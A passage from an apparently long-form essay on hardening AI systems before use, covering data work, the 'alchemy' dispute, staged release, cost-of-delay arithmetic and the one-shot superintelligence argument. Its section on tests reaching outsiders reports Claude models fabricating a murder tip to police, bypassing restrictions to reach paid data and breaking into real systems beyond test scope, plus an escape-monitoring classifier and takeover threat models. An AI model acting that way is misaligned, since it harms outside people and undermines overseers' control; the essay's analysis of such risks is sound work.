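Incentives discouraged catching such faults early. Papers about new models brought citations and jobs, while improvements to datasets were hard to track. University courses used small, tidy datasets, so graduates had little practice with large, messy ones. Clients expected "magic" and were reluctant to pay for good data, so some practitioners tuned a model's score for the client demonstration.

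The people who collected the data had even less to gain. A community health worker in India told one founder that the job paid 3,000 rupees a month regardless of how well the worker did it. Other field workers made up data. High payments could also cause problems, sometimes leading collectors to oversample and skew the data. One healthcare team got better results with a display that showed collectors the quality of their data as they recorded it. An aquaculture team saved a large part of a rare ocean dataset because someone's field notes included the time of a lunch break.

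The 92% figure needs careful interpretation because Sambasivan and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts, chose difficult settings and asked directly about data problems. It also counts wasted effort along with harm to patients. The evidence consists entirely of practitioners' own accounts, with no comparison group of teams that valued data work highly. The interviews therefore show how undervaluing this work can lead to failures, but they can't be used to estimate how many failures better rewards would prevent.

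They do complicate premise 3 of the hardening argument, that finding and fixing failures needs its own knowledge. Patrollers, nurses and farmers had much of the knowledge these teams lacked, so a better engineer working alone might have missed the same faults. Practitioners tended to consult such experts only after a model had gone wrong.

### The alchemy dispute

In 2017, machine learning researchers were arguing about whether their field had an engineering discipline. That December, Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, told the audience at the field's main conference that machine learning had become alchemy. He was accepting a prize for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier.

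Rahimi granted that alchemists had advanced metallurgy, dyeing and glassmaking, even though they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought machine learning methods that researchers couldn't explain were good enough for a photo-sharing service, but people had begun to use machine learning in health care and public debate. He read out an email from an engineer whose model's error rate had jumped from under 25% to nearly 100% after another team changed how the underlying software rounded numbers. He asked researchers for simple experiments and simple theorems that would explain why their methods worked.

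Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied that the charge was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. Engineers had built telescopes before there was a theory of optics to explain them, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He thought it was dangerous to dismiss methods because theory could not yet explain them, since the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years.

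One of Rahimi's examples shows how both could be right. He complained that researchers justified using *batch normalisation*, a technique that rescales the numbers passing through a network, with an explanation nobody had tested. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested it in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* and found that it had little to do with the technique's success. Batch normalisation still sped up training, much as Carl Bosch's lined converter held together while he still had the wrong theory of why steel cracked.

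Bosch, however, had found by experiment which conditions destroyed his steel. Durand and Lesley had no adequate theory of propellers either, but nobody would call their measured curves alchemy. Vincenti counted this kind of measurement without a full theory as engineering knowledge in its own right. It answers LeCun's worry about waiting for theory. It also gives Rahimi most of what he asked for, because an engineer who had measured how much rounding a training run could tolerate would have known what the other team's change might do.

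### Jordan's call for a new branch of engineering

Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, made a broader case in *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, published online in 2018 and in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2019. He began with an ultrasound during his wife's pregnancy. A geneticist pointed to white spots around the baby's heart and said they raised the risk of Down syndrome to one in 20. The test that could show whether the fetus had the syndrome carried a risk of about one in 300 of killing it.

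Jordan found that the evidence for the white spots came from a British study done a decade earlier with a lower-resolution machine. He concluded that the newer machine was probably showing spots the older one could not have detected, and the geneticist recalled that diagnoses had risen when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the test and had a healthy daughter. Jordan estimated that many other parents were getting the same warning that day, and that some of them would lose a healthy baby because of the test.

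Each part of that system had worked as intended. The study was sound for the machine it used, and the new machine took better pictures. The error was to use a measurement from one place and time in another, and no profession was responsible for checking it. Jordan observed that people put up buildings and bridges before civil engineering existed, and that some of them collapsed. He wanted a similar discipline for systems that combine data, machines and people. It would build on ideas such as inference, optimisation and uncertainty, as chemical engineering had built on chemistry.

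In her invited response, *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence"*, Barbara Grosz (2019) supported the call for a new discipline and Jordan's demand that such systems "should be built to work as claimed". She thought he had omitted an important lesson from history and a crucial dimension of the engineering challenge, and that both should shape the discipline. In his rejoinder, Jordan argued for adding economics to computing and statistics.

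### What exists now

Some parts of a discipline have appeared since. *AI engineering*, by the software researcher Jan Bosch, draws on more than 15 case studies and over 40 problems to set out a research agenda for taking models from prototype to deployment. It separates general problems, such as managing data and monitoring a model in use, from those of particular fields, such as the need for explanations and reproducible results in safety-critical systems. Because the agenda lists what people do not yet know how to do, it is better evidence that a discipline is needed than that one exists.

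Researchers have also created a conference on AI engineering, and in 2021 the conference where Rahimi spoke opened a track for papers on datasets and benchmarks. The track gives data work some of the prestige that Sambasivan and colleagues found it lacked. Practitioners can use Google's 28 tests, the readiness levels for machine learning and the reliability methods that Pan, Hong and Xie adapted.

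Most of these cover what an engineer should check. They contain few numbers like those ammonia engineers eventually had, which let a designer look up which steel would survive a given temperature and pressure. Such numbers are hard to collect for AI because models keep changing. A table of one model's failure rates may be obsolete within months, whereas steel behaves today as it did in 1913. Knowledge about what surrounds the model lasts longer. Li's proof about delayed payments will hold for any agent, and so will the calculation of how many trials it takes to confirm a failure rate.

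### When AI writes most of the code

AI now does much of the work that these disputes were about. By October 2026 it wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The laboratory reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. In an interview the following month, covered by The News International, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

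The 88% figure is a poor measure of how much work people still do, since a person who corrects one line and a person who designs the whole change would both count. But it helps explain how AI could write most of the code without speeding everything up. Suppose a new feature takes ten days: four to write the code, three to decide what to build and review the result, and three to test it. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the total falls to 6.4 days, and testing's share of the time rises from 30% to 47%. Even if writing the code took no time, the feature would still take six days.

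Scientists report something similar. For *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

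A backlog can grow even when testing speeds up. A laboratory that used to think of 10 hypotheses a month and test them all might now think of 20 and test 15. Its backlog would grow by five a month, even though it tests 50% more than before. The scientists were also describing their own impressions, and a quarter of them had the opposite experience.

Hardening also differs from testing a hypothesis, because it begins once somebody wants to use the research result that testing produced. The survey supports the claim that when ideas become easier to produce, more of them wait to be tested. One can infer from this that when results become easier to produce, more of them will wait for engineers, but that depends on how much of the engineering AI also makes easier.

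Some of this work should take much less effort. Software can inject faults into simulated services, as in Li's trials, and AlphaEvolve has already searched through probe designs for Google. If AI also made the testing in the ten-day example three times as fast, testing would take one day out of 4.4, a smaller share than at the start, and deciding and reviewing would be the bottleneck.

Other parts depend on events that nobody can speed up. The online shop would still have to run a small staged release for years to confirm a failure rate of one in 10,000, and the Nairobi trial had to follow each patient for 14 days. AI can simulate customers and patients, but someone then has to show that they resemble real ones. The inference is strongest where evidence has to come from use, and weakest for software whose failures a program can trigger and recognise.

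This work would not be valued more just because it became the bottleneck. Good data was already scarce for the practitioners Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed, yet collecting it earned little credit.

The change may also affect who has doubts. A programmer who has spent a week on a piece of code usually knows which part of it is fragile. Someone who approves code that an AI wrote in ten minutes knows it more as a committed user does, and MacKenzie found that committed users were the least uncertain. UC Irvine (2025) reported experiments in which people generally overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, though explanations that conveyed the model's uncertainty could reduce the overestimate. The experiments did not compare makers with users, so they do not test the trough. They do suggest that a reviewer's confidence is an unreliable guide to whether code works, and that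 a team may now need tests to find the weaknesses a programmer used to notice while writing it.

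## Can a system always be hardened before it is used?

The hardening argument concludes that engineers should harden a result before anyone uses it. That advice assumes that engineers can find the important failures in time, that waiting prevents more harm than it causes, and that there is some trial everyone would survive. Each assumption is sometimes doubtful. For example, tests before release can't find a weakness that only appears afterward.

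### Faults that appear only in use

Factories usually make a product more cheaply the more of it they have made, which economists call learning by doing. In *Inside the Black Box* (1982), Nathan Rosenberg described *learning by using*, which is what customers find out about a complicated product by operating it for a long time. For example, a jet engine that had been in service for ten years might cost only 30% as much to maintain as it did at first.

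Some of this knowledge goes back to the makers, who change the design. The rest stays with the users, who change how they run and maintain the product. An airline that doesn't know how long a turbine blade lasts has to inspect it often, but can inspect less often once many blades have worn out at a known rate. Airlines learn which precautions they can drop as well as which parts need fixing. This learning is hard to speed up because the blades have to fly for years.

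People keep finding new uses for software and new ways to abuse it. AI companies give this as a reason for *iterative deployment*, which means releasing gradually more capable systems and learning from each one. OpenAI argued for this in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), hoping to correct mistakes while they were small, give the public time to adapt, and avoid having only one chance to get a very powerful system right. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* also describes evaluations before and after launch. Companies earn money from each release, so they would have a reason to favour iterative deployment even if they learned little from it.

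Better tests before use would have caught some of the failures that people attribute to real-world conditions. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes hospital record systems, found the tool accurate in its own validation, but in hospitals it did far worse and missed about two-thirds of cases. A hospital could have discovered this by running the tool on its past records, without putting any patient at risk. The failure at Penda, where clinicians ignored correct advice, is a better example of one that could only be found in real use, because past records don't show how clinicians react to an alert.

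Staged release limits the harm done in learning such lessons, but it makes the first customers part of the test, often without their knowing it. People who join a drug trial give their consent, and an independent board can often recommend stopping it. A software company usually chooses its own test group, sees the results first and decides when to stop. Pedestrians near a driverless car have not agreed to take part in a test either, which fits Marres and Stark's view that street trials test society itself.

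A staged release also needs a way to withdraw the system. A company can do this with a model that runs on its own computers, but not with one that people have already downloaded.

### When a test reaches outsiders

Companies could protect the public from the risks of early testing by doing all of it in private, but only if those tests stayed contained, and tests of AI agents sometimes have not.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form and claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area". According to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue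 AI incidents* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms.

The police site marked the tip as spam, so no investigator received it. Anthropic found out on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

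Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that normally required a token or a fee. Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) adds that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none of them. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal in all these cases.

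Other incidents that year were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four security tests in which Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had switched off the model's usual cyber safeguards, so a released product should not be expected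 to do this at the same rate.

Finding the incidents was also hard. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of the security tests but overlooked a set that contained the fourth case. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as severe. Nineteen days after publishing that result, Anthropic discovered the false murder tip, which it ranks as much less severe.

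Anthropic has since started hardening the tests themselves. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to break out of a test. It blocks any such attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has also turned off live internet access in its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring works reliably.

Turning off internet access during a test protects outsiders, but it also prevents engineers from seeing how the model would behave online. They could build a copy of the police website, but they would then have to judge whether it was similar enough to the original. Pinch found this difficulty in every test. When an agent can act on the world, a more realistic test also carries more of the risks of actual use.

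### What waiting costs

Further testing also delays whatever good the system would do. Suppose a health service has software that warns doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs, and expects it to prevent 50 serious injuries a month. There is a 30% chance that the software has a hidden fault, which would cause 400 injuries before anyone traced and repaired it. Each month of testing has an even chance of exposing the fault if it is still there. After *m* months of testing,

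benefits lost = 50m

expected injuries from the fault = 0.3 × 400 × (1/2)ᵐ

The service could also release the software to a tenth of patients for a month. In this example, the fault would still appear but would injure only a tenth as many people.

| Choice | Injuries the software could have prevented | Expected injuries from the fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Test for one month | 50 | 60 | 110 |
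| Test for two months | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Release to a tenth of patients for one month | 45 | 12 | 57 |

One month of testing is slightly better than none, but a second month does more harm than good. If the fault would injure 4,000 people instead of 400, four months of testing is best. A fault ten times as harmful justifies only three more months because each month of testing halves the remaining risk, while each month of delay does the same amount of harm.

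The staged release is better in both cases only because a tenth of the patients means a tenth of the harm. Some failures can do as much harm in a small release as in a large one. If an AI model gives one user working instructions for a dangerous weapon, it matters little how few other users it has. If the 4,000 injuries could follow from a release of any size, the staged release would have an expected total of 1,245, slightly worse than releasing to everyone at once.

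Doing this calculation for a real system requires knowing how much good the system does each month, how likely a serious fault is, how much harm the fault would do before anyone stopped it, and how quickly testing would find it. People seldom know any of these before release. Penda had good reason to expect that AI Consult would help patients, yet a trial with more than 9,000 of them did not confirm it. If the true benefit is close to zero, patients lose almost nothing by waiting.

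The benefit of driverless cars is now fairly well known. Waymo reports that its cars have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers in the same areas. At that rate, every ten million miles that people drive instead means about 31 more injury crashes. Nobody could have calculated this when the service opened in 2020, because the figures come from the cars' use.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to estimate in advance how many more people would die if driverless cars were held back until they were much safer. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), they modelled road deaths over several decades under hundreds of sets of assumptions. Allowing the cars on sale when they were 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives in the long run than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. The result could change if early crashes led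 the public to reject the cars altogether.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that slowing down can give people valuable time to shape a technology. They object to treating the status quo as a goal in itself, as in resistance to self-driving cars. They also suggest asking why testing takes so long. Clinical trials may hold up new drugs however fast AI discovers them, so it is worth investigating whether computer simulation could replace part of a trial. In the drug-warning example, if tests found in a week what used to take a month, more thorough testing would be worthwhile and the software would still reach patients sooner.

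### Only one attempt

All these calculations assume that people can count the injuries afterwards and repair the fault. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that superhuman AI would not allow this. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) concerns any such AI built with "anything remotely like current techniques", a phrase from the thesis that Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* quotes. Their argument about the first critical attempt has roughly these premises:

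1. An AI far more capable than people could kill everyone if it acted to do so.
2. Nobody could recover from that failure or learn from it.
3. Until then, developers can test safety only on AIs that could not succeed in such an attempt.
4. Good behaviour in those tests is weak evidence about an AI that could succeed.
5. Engineers rarely get a new and poorly understood system right the first time, under conditions they could not test.

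The first AI with this ability must therefore already be safe, and developers who use current methods will almost certainly fail to make it so. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build one and that countries should cooperate to prevent it. They agree that failures in use can do far more damage than failures found earlier, but they doubt that more engineering before release would be enough.

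The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise. An AI that has no chance of taking over has little reason to try, so its developers learn little when it doesn't. It may also recognise that it is being tested. A summary of the book in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* makes both points, and adds that future AIs are unlikely to be mistaken about whether they could survive on their own.

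The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* illustrates the fifth premise with the Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe. Controllers lost contact with it after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours during the flight, and that these built up in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. This dormant fault became dangerous over months in space, where nobody could inspect the valve.

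Engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt. The James Webb Space Telescope unfolded in the two weeks after its launch in December 2021, on its way to an orbit about a million miles from Earth, where no repair crew could reach it. The failure of any one of 344 parts or steps could have ended the mission, but all of them worked. Its engineers had spent many years testing the pieces on the ground and knew what each was supposed to do. AI developers train their models without designing the parts, so they can't check them in the same way. NASA could also try again after losing a probe, and a successor to the lost Mars Observer reached orbit in 1997.

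### Can practice on weaker systems help?

Yann LeCun, who had rejected the charge that machine learning was alchemy, also rejects the idea that AI safety needs a special solution in advance. In a May 2024 post on X, he compared demanding one to asking engineers in 1925 to make long-distance jet travel safe. Nobody could have done that before the jet engine existed. Passenger jets later became extremely safe through decades of careful engineering and refinement.

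Part of that refinement came from investigating crashes, which Downer considers essential to the reliability of airliners. The comparison with airliners therefore supports LeCun only if people survive the early failures of superhuman AI. LeCun expects them to, because he thinks human-level AI will arrive gradually and engineers will build safety into it along the way. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about whether there will be a single decisive attempt.

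The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a different objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He found it absurd that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would give it control of the world without testing it. He wrote that engineers develop AI step by step, like any other technology, testing it before use and continuing to adjust it. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that developers will test, but they deny that any test can include the situation that matters. Pinker also assumes that testing is safely separate from use, and the incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute show that it isn't always.

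In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano complained that Yudkowsky conflates the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments and failures. The second claim does not follow from the first, and Christiano expected that "we will be able to learn a lot about alignment from experiments". A comment on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes his reply.

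Suppose AI improves over ten generations and only the tenth could take over the world. A developer's safety methods work on the first generation and have a 95% chance of carrying over from each generation to the next. The chance that they fail in at least one of the nine transitions is 37%. But the developer can notice and repair the early failures, so only a failure in the last transition, which has a 5% chance, threatens everyone. Gradual progress therefore greatly reduces the risk, though 5% would still be intolerable for an airliner.

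This calculation treats the last step like the others. A comment in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* denies that they are alike. People can observe failures and learn from them only before the critical point, because after it "failure kills the observer". Even if they approach that point in small steps, their safety methods must still work beyond it. If the first nine generations behaved well only because misbehaving had no chance of success, their record would not be evidence about the tenth. Even if all ten generations were alike, nine transitions without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per transition.

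The disagreement is thus about how far lessons from weaker AIs apply to stronger ones. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues give each side some support. Training Claude on dilemmas like those in the test carried over badly to other situations, but training it to advise people carried over well. None of those models could have taken over the world, so the experiments cannot show whether the results would hold for models that could.

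A review in Lawfare judged the book's thesis unproven because it leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. These are fair criticisms of the book's certainty, but they are less useful as a reason to go ahead, since the fault in the drug-warning software was also unproven and a one-month delay was still worthwhile. But anyone who refused to release a system until nobody could imagine a catastrophe would never release anything. The choice depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and the two sides have no agreed way to estimate that.

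### Making failures survivable

If no amount of testing will catch every failure, people can also prepare to withstand the ones it misses. Kapoor and colleagues call this *resilience* and consider it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so even a company that hardens its own model perfectly cannot protect people from everyone else's. They regard alignment as only one of many defences society needs.

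The spam filter on the Philadelphia police site is a small example. It kept a false tip from an AI model away from detectives, after Anthropic had failed to stop the tip and before Anthropic noticed it ten weeks later. Nobody needed to foresee that an AI model would send a false tip, because the police already had to deal with unreliable tips from people.

Resilience also affects how long to test. Suppose pharmacists check every prescription and would prevent three-quarters of the injuries that the fault in the drug-warning software would otherwise cause, so that it would injure 100 people instead of 400. Releasing the software immediately would then cause an expected 30 injuries, compared with a total of 65 after a month of testing and 48 with the staged release. Immediate release goes from one of the worse choices to the best, but only while the pharmacists check as carefully as they did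 before they had the software.

A system's safeguards can fade as people come to depend on it. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than people can guard against the risks. If an electricity company lets its manual procedures lapse because the AI works well, it can't fall back on them in an emergency. Maintaining them means paying staff to practise work that the AI normally does, which looks wasteful in most years.

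Resilience cannot help after a failure that kills everyone, but it might make such a failure less likely. An AI would have fewer ways to do great harm if power grids, laboratories and computer networks were better defended. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this would be enough, because they think people cannot foresee the methods of something much more intelligent than themselves.
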